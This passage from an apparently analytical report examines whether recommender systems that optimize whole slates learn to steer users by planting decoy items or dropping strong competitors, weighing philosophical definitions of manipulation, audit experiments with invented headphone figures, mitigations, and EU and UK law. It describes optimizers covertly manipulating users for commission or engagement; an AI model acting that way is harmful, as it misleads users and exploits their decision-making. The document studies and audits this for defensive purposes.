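The slate examples so far are calculations and simulations, but trained systems have also steered real people. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a general method. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one decision to the next, models how people behave in a task, and an adversary then learns to push their behaviour towards a chosen pattern.

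The researchers tested the method on three tasks, and the adversary succeeded in all of them. One was a bandit task, in which people choose repeatedly between options and learn from the rewards. Another required people to hold back a response, and in the third, their decisions affected another player.

This is good evidence that a system can learn to influence choices from behaviour alone, without a list of human biases, but it is weaker evidence about slates. In the bandit task, the software got the reward information from a server before each choice, so the adversary could influence people through their experience over many rounds. A recommender that selects companions has much less control, because it often gets one choice from each slate and users can leave at any time.

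Theocharous and colleagues, some of them at Adobe, proposed in the same year that recommenders should model cognitive biases directly. Their examples include the decoy effect, loss aversion and a preference for novelty. They wanted such systems to benefit both marketers and consumers, and wrote that this technology "does not exist in the industry".

Some of the necessary parts have appeared since then. DeepHalo can represent a decoy's effect on its target, and Kuaishou's system chooses among whole lists on a live platform. But neither system's tests checked whether a live recommender had learned to place decoys.

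## Judging whether an arrangement is choice architecture or manipulation

If a live recommender learned to place decoys, it would influence its users without telling them. Showing a pizzeria beside a noodle bar also influences users, but few people would object to that. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several criteria for telling manipulation from ordinary influence, and the criteria lead to different conclusions about some of the slates an optimizer is likely to find.

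Four cases illustrate the differences. In the first, a lunch app cannot reliably predict what a user wants, so it gives its second slot to a pizzeria instead of another noodle bar. In the second, a shop shows a memory card beside a camera that needs one. The third and fourth come from the calculations in the previous section. In the third, a platform replaces the competitor that users like best with a weak filler, which nearly doubles the target's share. In the fourth, the platform keeps the competitor and adds a decoy that the target dominates, which raises the target's share by about a third. In all four cases, everything the platform states about the items is true and no price changes.

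### What each account looks for

Thaler and Sunstein use "choice architecture" to mean the way options and information are presented to someone making a decision. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* summarizes their definition of a nudge as a change to this architecture that predictably guides behaviour without restricting options or altering economic incentives. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), says Thaler and Sunstein had in mind influences meant to help people choose better. For example, a cafeteria might put its healthier food at eye level. Calling something a nudge doesn't settle whether it is manipulative, and philosophers still disagree about which nudges are.

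Sunstein separately defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This definition makes manipulation a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how much deliberation is sufficient.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily notice even if they tried to work out what was affecting their decision. They say the manipulator also acts intentionally and exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They accept that manipulation can cost people money but consider the damage to autonomy more serious.

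Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for those states. For example, the manipulator may try to make someone believe something false or give too much attention to something that matters little for the choice. His 2025 version treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which also covers pressure that makes people act against their own better judgement.

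Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. Influence can be manipulative even if the manipulator believes that such reasons exist. For example, a salesperson who is sure that a car suits a buyer can still manipulate the buyer by appealing to pride.

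*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four properties that a definition of manipulation might include, but doesn't commit to a single definition. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if its behaviour can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The fourth property is harm.

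### How the four cases come out

| Question | Varied slate | Accessory beside a camera | Weak filler | Dominated decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a nudge? | Yes | Yes | Only if the competitor is easy to find elsewhere | In form, though it isn't meant to improve the choice |
| Does it engage deliberation too little? | No | No | Arguable | Depends on how the decoy works |
| Is it hidden influence that exploits a weakness? | No | No | Yes, if users trust the list to show the best options | Yes, unless users can easily see why it is there |
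| Does it induce a faulty belief or misplaced attention? | No | Only if the accessory wrongly seems necessary | Yes, if users trust the list to show the best options | Usually |
| Is the platform careless about revealing reasons? | Yes, if it considered only engagement | Yes, if it considered only sales | Yes | Yes |
| Which of the four properties can apply? | All except harm | All except harm | All | All |

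The varied slate and the accessory pass most of the tests. A pizzeria gives the user a real alternative, and anyone buying a camera can see why the shop is offering a memory card. If the platform explained either arrangement, most users would have no reason to change their choice.

Klenk's definition is the main exception because it depends on why the platform chose the slate. Many of the online tests described earlier measured clicks, bookings or time in the app. A team that adds variety only because such a number goes up is careless in Klenk's sense, even if the slate does help users discover what they want. Klenk's own example is a meditation app that sends reminders. The question is whether the designers would have sent them even if they gave users no insight into their reasons to meditate. If so, the reminders are manipulative. (The article's wording of this example reverses the yes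 and no answers, but the definition makes the intended verdict clear.)

Klenk accepts that this makes much of commerce manipulative, because in his account manipulation isn't always wrong. The outcome of his test depends more on the team than on the slate, so two companies could show identical lunch options and only one of them count as manipulative.

The four properties described by Carroll and colleagues raise a different problem. An optimizer can have an incentive to show the pizzeria and can plan to do so, and few users understand how the optimizer works. In that case, only harm separates the pizzeria from the decoy, and Carroll and colleagues consider harm the most value-laden of the four. They describe a proposal to avoid this problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulative, but object that a system that orders maths exercises to help students learn would then count as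 manipulative. A person can also ask to be influenced in this way.

### The filler changes the options, the decoy changes the comparison

The filler case is hard to classify because it doesn't interfere with anyone's reasoning. Many users choose the target only because the item they liked better is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that "manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options" but instead perverts how the person decides. By that standard, removing a competitor isn't manipulation.

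The example with the filler isn't clearly coercion either. Carroll and colleagues use a definition by the philosopher Allen Wood, in which coercion reduces a person's acceptable choices to one. They suggest that a recommender could exert coercive power by hiding results from users who rely on it. But almost half of the users in the example choose nothing, so they evidently have another acceptable choice. Users may also be able to find the competitor by searching.

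A list's heading can turn the omission into manipulation. If the heading is "Best matches for you", leaving out the best match gives users a false belief, which is manipulation by Noggle's standard. The influence is also hard to detect, because users are less likely to notice a missing item than anything on the slate. If the heading is "Sponsored", users have less reason to assume that the list includes the best option, so the case for calling the omission manipulation is weaker.

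Adding a decoy leaves the target and the competitor on the slate at unchanged prices, so it has the form of a nudge. This answers the objection that it restricts choice, but if Raz is right that manipulation doesn't restrict options, the decoy could still be manipulative. *Nudging Sustainable Choices* makes a similar defence of explanations written by a language model, arguing that they preserve autonomy because they change how the system describes the options but not which options it offers. In its two experiments, 529 people chose among instant coffees or hotels. Plainly disclosing sustainability information left choices essentially unchanged. Framing the same information differently raised the share of sustainable choices to 69 percent, and adding a social norm raised it to 67 percent. The presentation changed what people chose, which is the kind of influence that critics of nudges worry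 about.

Under Sunstein's definition, it is less clear than one might expect whether decoys are manipulative. Simonson's recordings of students thinking aloud suggest that people may deliberate more when they choose a dominating option. If a decoy works by giving people a way to justify choosing the target, it engages their deliberation but gives them a poor reason for the choice.

The decoy also raises the question of what must be hidden for an influence to count as manipulation. Users can see the decoy, its price and its rating, but not why the platform put it there. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it is successfully hidden, so a user who works out the decoy's purpose hasn't been manipulated. Klenk objects that this makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is, and that it encourages governments to educate users when they should be regulating platforms.

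He gives the example of a woman who works in online marketing and sees more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Likewise, a decoy might still make the target look better to a shopper who knows about decoys. Carroll and colleagues argue that manipulation must be covert. In their view, someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Neither description fits the shopper well, because the decoy doesn't give a good argument for the target or remove the alternatives. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) more cautiously treats covertness as a useful sign of manipulation that fails when the influence is open, as in guilt trips.

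### Manipulation and harm don't always go together

The filler is less clearly manipulative than the decoy, but it does more harm in the earlier examples. If preferences are fixed, the half of users who would have chosen the competitor all end up with something they like less. The decoy lowers the competitor's share by only about 6 points. Someone who judged slates only by whether they were manipulative could therefore object to the decoy and overlook the larger loss from the filler.

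Steering can also help people. In the SlateQ simulation, the system left out appealing but low-quality documents, and users ended up with better ones. A platform that removed a popular competitor to the item it was promoting would have the same effect if that item was better for users. The steering would then not be harmful, but it would still be hidden influence, because users don't know what the platform removed.

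Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A common view, which the entry attributes to Marcia Baron among others, is that manipulation is presumed wrong unless something about the situation removes or outweighs the objection. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because so much of it helps people get along. Harm alone can't explain the objection to manipulation, since people argue about whether paternalistic nudges are wrong even when they agree that the nudges benefit everyone concerned.

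People can object to a platform's method even when it leads to a good outcome. If a decoy led them to a cheaper phone contract, they would have less to complain about, but they could still say that the platform should have told them the contract was cheaper.

### Some arrangement is unavoidable

A slate has to contain something, and whatever it contains will affect what people choose. Defenders of nudges make the same point about doctors, who can describe an operation as having a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent fatality rate. Even a doctor who gives both figures has to say one of them first. They argue that if some influence is inevitable, choosing its direction can't be manipulation.

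The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with an example. A man is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another, and he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Someone was bound to bump into the rival, but that doesn't excuse pushing him off the train. Similarly, companions always affect a target, but that doesn't make it acceptable to choose a companion because it will mislead people.

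The argument from unavoidability still rules out condemning a slate merely because it influenced someone, since any other slate would have done so too. A random slate isn't a neutral standard, because it would also influence people and would be less useful to them. A critic has to compare the slate with others the platform could have shown, and ask why the platform preferred this one.

That comparison gives different results in the four cases. The lunch app had to fill its second slot and had a good reason to choose the pizzeria. The platform that showed a filler also had a slot to fill, but it had a more popular item available. A platform that recommends a short list rarely needs to include a decoy, an option that is worse than another on the same list. A site that lists every flight will include such options without anyone planting them, so the complaint there would be about highlighting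 one.

### An optimizer has no intentions

Susser and colleagues believe that manipulation has to be intentional. If they are right, a slate optimizer may seem incapable of it, because it selects the slate with the highest value whether or not anyone involved wants to mislead users.

One reply is to look for intention in the people around the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several grounds for attributing intent to an AI system, including its designers' aims, the product's purpose and the system's foreseeable effects. Attributing intent from foreseeable effects resembles negligence, where people can be responsible for harm they should have expected. According to the paper, attributing intent becomes more complicated when a system acts independently of its designer, as deep learning systems can.

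A team can foresee filler more easily than a decoy. If the team rewards a system for commission and lets it choose whole slates, it should expect the system to leave out popular items that earn little. It is much harder to predict whether the system will find a decoy that works, because decoy effects seem to be small outside the laboratory. But if the team keeps a decoy after seeing an experiment in which it produced the gain, the team is using it deliberately.

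Another reply is that manipulation may not require an intention to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues report that Baron thinks it is enough to intend some aim and be reckless about how one achieves it. Klenk similarly requires that the manipulator have an aim and disregard whether the method reveals reasons. A team that asks only whether revenue rose meets both descriptions, even if no one planned to deceive.

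It is also possible to define intent without assuming that the system has a mind. Carroll and colleagues describe a definition by Henry Ashton, one of the paper's authors, that draws on criminal law. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. These conditions separate systems that might show exactly the same slate:

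| System | Does it foresee that the companion will help the target? |
|---|---|
| Ranks items by their separate scores | No, because it never predicts the effect of a companion |
| Predicts each item's share on every slate it considers | Yes |
| Predicts only the total reward from each list | It foresees the gain but not necessarily where the gain comes from |

Carroll and colleagues say that attributing intent to a system in this way doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility. It does help to separate a pattern from an accident. A platform that tests random companions for an item will sometimes put a decoy beside its target by chance. If intent weren't required, that single slate could count as manipulation if it was covert and harmful and raised the system's reward. Requiring intent means a reviewer would ask whether the system keeps choosing the decoy after learning the decoy's effect.

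Klenk raises the possibility that machines can't aim to reveal reasons at all. In 2021 he argued that most AI systems couldn't understand causes, let alone what it means for something to be a reason. If so, every recommender that influences people is careless in his sense, and his test can't be used to distinguish a varied slate from one that contains a decoy. The test is still useful when applied to the people who choose the objective and decide which results to keep.

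### If people form preferences as they choose

In the headphone example, some customers would choose B when shown only A and B, but A once the shop adds the decoy, D. If people work out their preferences while they are choosing, these customers may have had no preference between A and B beforehand, so the decoy did not necessarily lead them away from what they really wanted. Showing only A and B also creates a context, and the choice customers make there is not automatically better evidence of what they want than the choice they make with D present.

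Carroll and colleagues discuss a similar problem with measuring how recommenders change people over time. Some researchers compare those changes with the ones that would have happened without the recommender. But "without the recommender" could mean with a random list, a chronological list, another company's recommender or no platform at all, and each would give a different baseline. People can also change for the worse without any recommender.

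A more modest baseline is consistency. Das (2026), in *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once*, imagines someone who values coffee at 8, juice at 7 and tea at 6. Shown all three drinks together, they may overlook the coffee and take the juice. If they compare coffee with tea first, and then the winner with juice, they end up with coffee. Das treats a choice as a consistent preference if it is the same in both formats. The work is theoretical and assumes that each drink has a true value, which the sceptic doubts, but consistency can be used as a baseline without that assumption.

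Someone who chooses B over A whatever else is on the slate has a settled preference, and a platform that replaces B with a filler frustrates it. If a person's choice changes with the other items shown, they have no settled preference, so no slate can give them the right answer. Huber and colleagues expect decoys to work mainly on people who are close to indifferent. The argument from constructed preferences is therefore a partial defence of the decoy but a poor defence of the filler, which also takes B away from people who were sure they wanted it.

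Consistency is also a limited test of preference, because the order of comparisons can matter. In Simonson and Tversky's experiment with computer memory, the prices people had seen in an earlier choice changed what they chose next. An analyst would have to vary the order as well as the items shown together before calling a preference settled.

Another approach is to ask people about the method instead of the products. A shopper who can't decide between two pairs of headphones can still have a clear opinion about a shop that displays a worse pair to influence the choice. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how they want to behave in future, such as how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and whether they approve of a change after it has happened. Approval given afterwards is weaker evidence, since the influence may have produced it. A platform also has a conflict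 of interest if its users say they want to spend less time or money there.

We can also judge the reasons a slate gives people for their choices, even if we don't know what they truly prefer. D may be worse than A in every respect, but that alone doesn't show that A is better than B. If the comparison with D changes someone's choice between A and B, it matters whether they learned anything relevant from D.

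### When a decoy is misleading evidence

Seeing that an item is better than another can be a good reason to choose it. In the earlier example, seeing that A was better than D raised the chance that A was also better than B from a half to two thirds, but only because D could have turned out better than A. A shopper who doesn't know that the shop picked D because it was worse will make the same inference and end up too confident in A.

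If inference causes the attraction effect, a planted decoy is misleading evidence. The shop hasn't stated anything false, but Carroll and colleagues point out that people can manipulate others with true statements that have false implications. Their example is someone who tells a traveller about real, recent plane crashes to stop them from boarding a plane. Putting a decoy on a list headed "recommended for you" implies that the platform chose it on its merits.

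Planted decoys also make comparisons with ordinary items less informative, even for a shopper who isn't fooled. Suppose a shopper knows that half of all third items are decoys for A and the rest were chosen without regard to A. A decoy is always worse than A, and an ordinary item is worse half the time. When the shopper sees that D is worse than A, the chance that D is a decoy is two thirds. The chance that A is better than B is then 56 percent, compared with 67 percent if all third items were ordinary.

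The objection changes if the attraction effect occurs instead because the target is easy to justify. In that case, the decoy lets people justify choosing A because it is cheaper and better than D. That is true but irrelevant to the choice between A and B. This fits the philosopher Claudia Mills's description of manipulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. Someone torn between two equally good products may lose nothing by breaking the tie this way, though the platform has decided which product the tie-break favors.

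If the decoy instead changes how large a difference in price or quality looks, people may not be reasoning from it at all. This effect would most clearly count as manipulation under Sunstein's definition. It would also be the hardest to correct, because telling shoppers why D is on the slate should weaken an effect that depends on inference but may do little to change how large a difference looks. The experiments described earlier don't establish a single cause, and more than one may operate at once.

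The origin of the worse item matters as much as its psychological effect. On the diamond site, independent sellers sometimes price a smaller stone above a larger one, and a shopper who notices this learns something real about the larger stone's price. If the jeweller had listed the smaller stone to make the larger one look like a bargain, the same comparison would be misleading. An optimizer that searches a catalogue for items to show beside a target falls between these two cases. It uses an existing item at its existing price, but shows it because doing so helps sell the target. A shopper who thinks the two items appeared together by chance is mistaken.

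## Checking a slate optimizer for steering and setting limits

Shoppers can't tell whether two items appear together by chance or because one helps to sell the other, and the optimizer's engineers may not know either. A reviewer with access to the platform can find out by changing the slates and recording what people choose. Decoys and missing competitors need separate tests, because an experiment that keeps a competitor on the slate can't measure the gain from leaving it out.

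### Replacing the optimizer's companions

The reviewer first lists the targets to check, such as the items that earn the platform the most per sale, and the strongest competitor of each. The reviewer should fix this list before seeing any results, because if 1,000 pairs are tested at the 5 percent level, about 50 will look suspicious even if companions have no effect.

Next, the reviewer stops the optimizer from retraining and finds the sessions in which it would show both the target and its competitor. A random half of users see the optimizer's slates. For the other half, the reviewer keeps the target and competitor in place and replaces their companions with random items of similar relevance. Relevance should measure how well an item suits the user, not what the platform earns from it. Past decoys may have raised relevance scores learned from ordinary clicks, so it is safer to estimate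 relevance from slates with random companions.

In this invented example, a shop earns $20 on each pair of its own-brand headphones, A, and $8 on every other pair, including the competitor, B. Each version of the slate is shown in 100,000 sessions.

| Outcome | Optimizer's companions | Random companions |
|---|---|---|
| Bought A | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Bought B | 1,100 | 1,250 |
| Bought a companion | 50 | 150 |
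| Bought nothing | 97,350 | 97,400 |
| Returned A | 180 | 96 |
| Returned another pair | 92 | 112 |
| Shop's margin before returns | $39,200 | $35,200 |
| Shop's margin after returns | $34,864 | $32,384 |

A sells 300 more pairs with the optimizer's companions than with random ones. The optimizer's companions are less popular, but under MNL that would give A only about one extra sale. Differences in taste could explain at most 150, because the random companions sold 150 pairs and all of those buyers might have chosen A if the companions had not been there. Fixed preferences can't explain the other 150 extra sales, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The reviewer can conclude that the optimizer's companions changed how people chose.

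If the random companions had sold 450 pairs, the same 300 extra sales could have been a false alarm, because the random draw might have included several cheap models similar to A that took A's buyers. The reviewer could then repeat the test with companions less like A.

### Putting a missing competitor back

To test for missing competitors, the reviewer takes sessions in which the optimizer showed the target without its competitor and, in a random half of them, replaces the least relevant companion with the competitor. In the two-slot example from the section on optimizers, this swap would roughly halve the target's share.

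Any strong item would take some of the target's sales, so a fall in the target's share isn't enough to show steering. The reviewer also needs to know why the optimizer left the competitor out. To find out, the reviewer can rerun the optimizer on the same sessions with every choice worth the same amount, without showing users the results. If the competitor returns to the slate, the optimizer had left it out because of the difference in value. If it stays out, the cause may be a rule for variety or a poor estimate of its relevance.

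### Counting dominated items

The experiment shows that companions changed choices, but not how. To look for decoys, the reviewer can count the slates that contain an item dominated by the target but not by the competitor, then do the same for slates that rank the same candidates by relevance alone. The reviewer can also count decoys for the competitor. If the target has a decoy on 30 percent of the optimizer's slates and 12 percent of the relevance-only slates, while the competitor has one on 5 and 11 percent, the optimizer favours decoys for the target. If the target had a decoy on 30 percent of both kinds of slate, the likelier explanation would be that the catalogue contains many poor products.

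Ordinary search results contain many dominated items. Mo, Matsumoto and colleagues (2022), in *Decoy Effect of Recommendation Systems on Real E-commerce Websites*, collected the top 100 results for "monitor" daily for 30 days from Amazon's Japanese and Australian sites and the Chinese retailer JD. They looked for decoys within each row because 27 students in a preliminary study had tended to click items in the same row one after another. On an average day, just under a fifth of the rows on each Amazon site and more than half of the rows on JD contained a decoy. JD's rows have five items and Amazon's have four, so a JD row has more chances for one item to dominate another. Mo and colleagues say that such figures don't indicate intent.

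Their formula also checks only whether another item in the row dominates the suspected decoy. An item that is worse than both the target and the competitor would count as a decoy, although it gives no clear reason to prefer either one.

Mo and colleagues then asked 20 other students to choose from rows copied from the sites, both with the decoys and with random non-decoy items in their place. Without the decoys, the targets lost two to five times as much share as the competitors. A popular item loses more percentage points than an unpopular one even under MNL, so a larger loss for the target isn't always a context effect. The JD result is harder to explain this way, because people there chose the competitors more often than the targets. But everyone saw the rows without decoys first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

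A count of this kind needs attributes that the reviewer can compare. In *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) treat a search result as a decoy if it is similar to another result but much less relevant. They propose comparing search systems by the number of such pairs at a given level of accuracy. Accuracy has to be taken into account because a system that returned only irrelevant results would have no decoy pairs. In their tests, two of the more accurate systems were also less vulnerable to decoys by this measure, so a system can have fewer decoys without giving worse results.

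### When a dominated item isn't a decoy

An item can be worse in every listed respect and still have something people want. *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (edited by Felfernig, Chen and Mandl, 2011) includes an experiment by Erich Teppan and Alexander Felfernig with real Austrian savings accounts. The 247 students chose between account A, which paid 3.00 percent and locked up the money for two years, and account B, which paid 3.77 percent and locked it up for four. Some also saw a third account.

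| Third account | Chose A | Chose B | Chose the third account |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 34% | not shown |
| 2.75% for two years, worse than A | 63% | 18% | 18% |
| 3.60% for four years, worse than B | 48% | 48% | 4% |

Nearly a fifth of the students who saw the 2.75 percent account chose it. Teppan and Felfernig think they chose it because its bank had a better reputation. A program that looked only at interest rates and terms would have flagged this popular account as a decoy.

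The popularity of that account also makes the result harder to interpret. B's share was 30 points lower with A's supposed decoy than with B's. But many of the students who chose the 2.75 percent account might otherwise have chosen B, so differences in taste could explain up to 18 of those points. The remaining 11 or so (the figures are rounded) could be due to chance in groups of about 50.

### Who gains from the change

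In the headphone test, the shop's margin rises by $4,000 before returns. Teppan and Felfernig noted that a bank could use decoys this way, to move customers towards products on which it earns more. A reviewer can test for such steering by checking whether the companions raise sales mostly for high-margin targets. If they raise sales of low-margin products just as often, the optimizer may simply be finding combinations that people like.

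The returns show how the change affected buyers. When A was shown with random companions, people returned 8 percent of the pairs they bought. If the 1,200 people who would have bought A anyway return it at the same rate with the optimizer's companions, the other 300 buyers return 84 pairs, or 28 percent. The shop earns $2,480 more with the optimizer's companions, but about the same number of people keep their headphones in both versions, and there is no sign that customers have gained.

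If the extra buyers had returned only 8 percent of their headphones, the experiment would still show that companions influenced choices but would give no evidence of regret. The slate might have drawn attention to a real advantage of A. But people may keep headphones without finding out that they would have liked B more, so a low return rate doesn't show that the slate helped them choose well. The reviewer can also ask people a month later whether they would make the same choice again. This survey should cover everyone in the experiment, including those who bought B or nothing, because the companions may have changed who bought anything.

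### Removing decoys or balancing them

If a check finds steering, the platform can change the slates, the optimizer or its objective. No single limit fully addresses both decoys and missing competitors.

| Limit | Does it stop decoys? | Does it stop fillers from replacing strong competitors? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove dominated items | Only the obvious ones | No |
| Balance decoys against each other | Partly | No |
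| Optimize with MNL | It stops deliberate selection | No |
| Guarantee a slot for the best match | No | Yes |
| Base rewards on later outcomes | It reduces the gain | It reduces the gain |
| Give users sorting and comparison tools | For some users | For some users |

The simplest limit is to delete dominated items from the slate. In *Biases in Decision Making*, Felfernig describes a model that compares the items in a result set, finds which ones dominate others, and identifies the decoys to remove. A strict filter hides products such as the savings account from the better-known bank, and it lets through decoys that are only narrowly undominated. Suppose headphones A cost $40 and have a sound rating of 60. A $39 pair with a rating of 40 passes the filter because it is a dollar cheaper, though it may increase A's appeal as much as a dominated pair would. Items that make the target a compromise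 also pass, because nothing dominates them.

Deleting decoys could also make choosing harder. Felfernig, Atas and colleagues (2018) say in *Biases in Group Decisions* that decoys can help people decide faster and with more confidence, because decoys make a choice easier to explain.

Teppan and Felfernig's 2012 method, as summarized by Mo and colleagues, tries to reduce a decoy's influence. The system first scores each item only on its own attributes. It then calculates a second score that also depends on the items nearby, so an item scores higher if its neighbours are worse. A difference between the two scores indicates that the item is benefiting from its neighbours, and the system reorders the items to reduce this effect.

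Teppan, Friedrich and Felfernig (2010), in *Impacts of Decoy Effects on the Decision Making Ability*, define decoy minimization differently, as adding decoys that neutralize one another. Counting each option's wins on price and rating shows how this could work. In the example that introduced decoys, headphones A beat B on price and B beat A on rating, so each has one win. Decoy D is worse than A in both respects but cheaper than B, so it adds two wins for A and one for B, and A leads three to two. The shop then adds E, which is worse than B in both respects but has a higher rating than A. This adds two wins for B and one for A, so each has four.

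Half of this slate is now products that few people should buy. Equal counts also don't guarantee that the decoys cancel out, since shoppers may notice D and overlook E. The platform would still need an experiment to check whether people chose between A and B as they did without the decoys.

### Changing what the optimizer can gain

An optimizer that uses MNL to predict choices won't select a decoy for its effect on the target, because MNL predicts no such effect. It may still select one by accident, because it can score higher by showing the target with items that few people choose. If the decoy works, retraining raises the target's weight, unless the platform estimates weights from slates whose other items were picked at random. A system that uses MNL also can't learn about useful combinations, such as a memory card that makes a camera more appealing.

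The optimizer can still drop a strong competitor under MNL. An exposure floor can prevent this by requiring that the items that best match the user appear on a minimum share of slates. In the two-slot example, showing the competitor every time lowers the slate's value to the platform from 4.8 to 4.5, or about 6 percent. With three slots and a decoy available, the same rule lowers the value from 5.6 to 5.0, but the best slate still includes the decoy. The floor works best alongside a limit on decoys.

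The floor should not cover every slot, or the best matches could fill the slate with near-duplicates. The platform also has to calculate the matches without using its profit margins, or the item the optimizer is steering users toward could count as their best match.

Another option is to reward the optimizer only for purchases that people keep. In the headphone example, this cuts the shop's gain from $4,000 to $2,480, which still leaves a reason to steer. The optimizer's companions cause 64 more returns, so each return would have to cost the shop about $39 more to eliminate the gain. The optimizer also couldn't learn from a sale until the return period ended. Where people can't return what they choose, as with a film, the platform needs surveys or later behaviour, which are harder to interpret.

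### Giving users more control

Sorting the whole catalogue by price or rating lets users find a competitor that the optimizer left out. But it may still leave a decoy next to its target. Sorted by price, D appears between A and B, next to the headphones it was meant to promote. Sorting also hides quality differences that no single column measures, and it helps only the people who use it.

Comparison tools can present the same information differently. According to Mo and colleagues, Dimara and colleagues built a tool that lets users discard distracting attributes, and suggested that showing attributes as bar charts could weaken the decoy effect. Das recommends showing items two at a time, on the theory that people with limited attention are then less likely to overlook the best one. Ten items would take nine comparisons, and Das accepts that this requires more mental effort than a single list.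 The platform would also have to set the order, which can affect what people choose.

### EU rules on unfair practices and platform design

EU law's main tests for steering concern whether a practice distorts people's decisions, though the law doesn't mention slate optimizers. For businesses selling to consumers, the most general test is in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Materially distorting behaviour means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

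A randomized test can show that a decoy changed what people bought, but not by itself that the decoy impaired their ability to decide, since useful information also changes purchases. The directive's average-consumer test is not statistical. If a decoy changes one purchase in a hundred, a platform might argue that it didn't affect the average consumer, but a court could still find that the practice would mislead a reasonably observant person.

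Omitting a competitor is easier to challenge if the platform made a claim about the list. For example, the heading "Best matches" could be misleading if the optimizer removed the best match to earn more commission. The directive also requires marketplaces that let people search for products from different sellers to disclose the main factors behind the ranking, and it bans undisclosed payments for a higher place in search results.

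The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, with exemptions for most small firms. Article 25, reproduced in Prighter's *Online interface design and organisation* (2025), bans online interfaces that deceive or manipulate the people using them. The ban applies to how a platform builds, arranges and runs its interface, and it also covers other practices that materially distort or hamper free and informed choice. According to BVDW (2025), a German digital industry association, the DSA's description of such practices covers distortion that occurs "either intentionally or in fact". A complainant would therefore not have to prove that anyone planned the decoy, but would have to persuade a regulator that choosing which items appear with a target counts as designing or organising an interface.

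Article 25 also excludes practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers. Most decoys used to sell products to consumers probably fall under the directive. Article 25 is more likely to apply where nobody is selling anything, though the directive may cover some of those cases too, because the European Commission interprets commercial decisions broadly enough to include continuing to scroll through a feed.

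Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and why they matter. If users can choose between several versions of a ranking, the platform must make it easy to switch. A complainant could argue that a platform broke the disclosure rule by failing to mention that commission strongly affected its slates. But if the platform did disclose commission's effect, Article 27 would not stop the optimizer from using decoys.

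The largest platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks from their design. The University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) explains that the Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok fall under these duties. The findings concern how the service's design controls users' behaviour and engagement. To act against a slate optimizer under the same duties, a regulator would have to show a serious risk across the service, such as harm to consumer protection, not just one misleading slate.

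### The AI Act and proposed rules

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025 and has a higher threshold. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

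The Commission recognized in its February 2025 guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques its provider didn't intend, so an optimizer that discovered decoys by itself would not automatically escape the ban. Showing enough harm is the bigger obstacle for a complainant. Buying a slightly worse pair of headphones is unlikely to qualify, but steering people in financial difficulty towards expensive loans might. The Act also counts harm that accumulates over time, so small losses could matter if they added up to serious harm to a person or group.

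The planned Digital Fairness Act could set clearer rules. The Commission consulted on it in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026, which would create no duties until the European Parliament and member states adopt it. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, wants the law to address designs that steer behaviour without directly deceiving anyone. BVDW wants a clearer line between unfair manipulation and permissible design, and asks lawmakers to consider economic realities as well as users' interests. A rule against deception would miss most decoys, but a rule against any steering could also restrict recommending a helpful accessory or showing a varied slate.

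The UK's Competition and Markets Authority included decoys in its 2022 taxonomy of online choice architecture, in the same category as choice overload. The taxonomy describes ways that design can harm consumers and competition, but it doesn't ban any of them. Action against a decoy would have to rely on UK law on unfair commercial practices, now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. As in the EU, the authority would generally have to show that the practice was likely to change the average consumer's decision.

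### Cases so far

There appears to be no published decision under any of these rules about companions that an optimizer chose to promote a target. Regulators and campaigners have concentrated on designs that are easier to see. When the Commission fined X in December 2025, the deceptive design it found was the blue checkmark on accounts. The examples in EDRi's *New research shows online platforms use manipulative design to influence users* include a false countdown timer on the shopping site Shein and the difficulty of deleting a Facebook account. Anyone can check whether a discount ends when its timer does, but proving that an optimizer uses decoys requires logs and an experiment.

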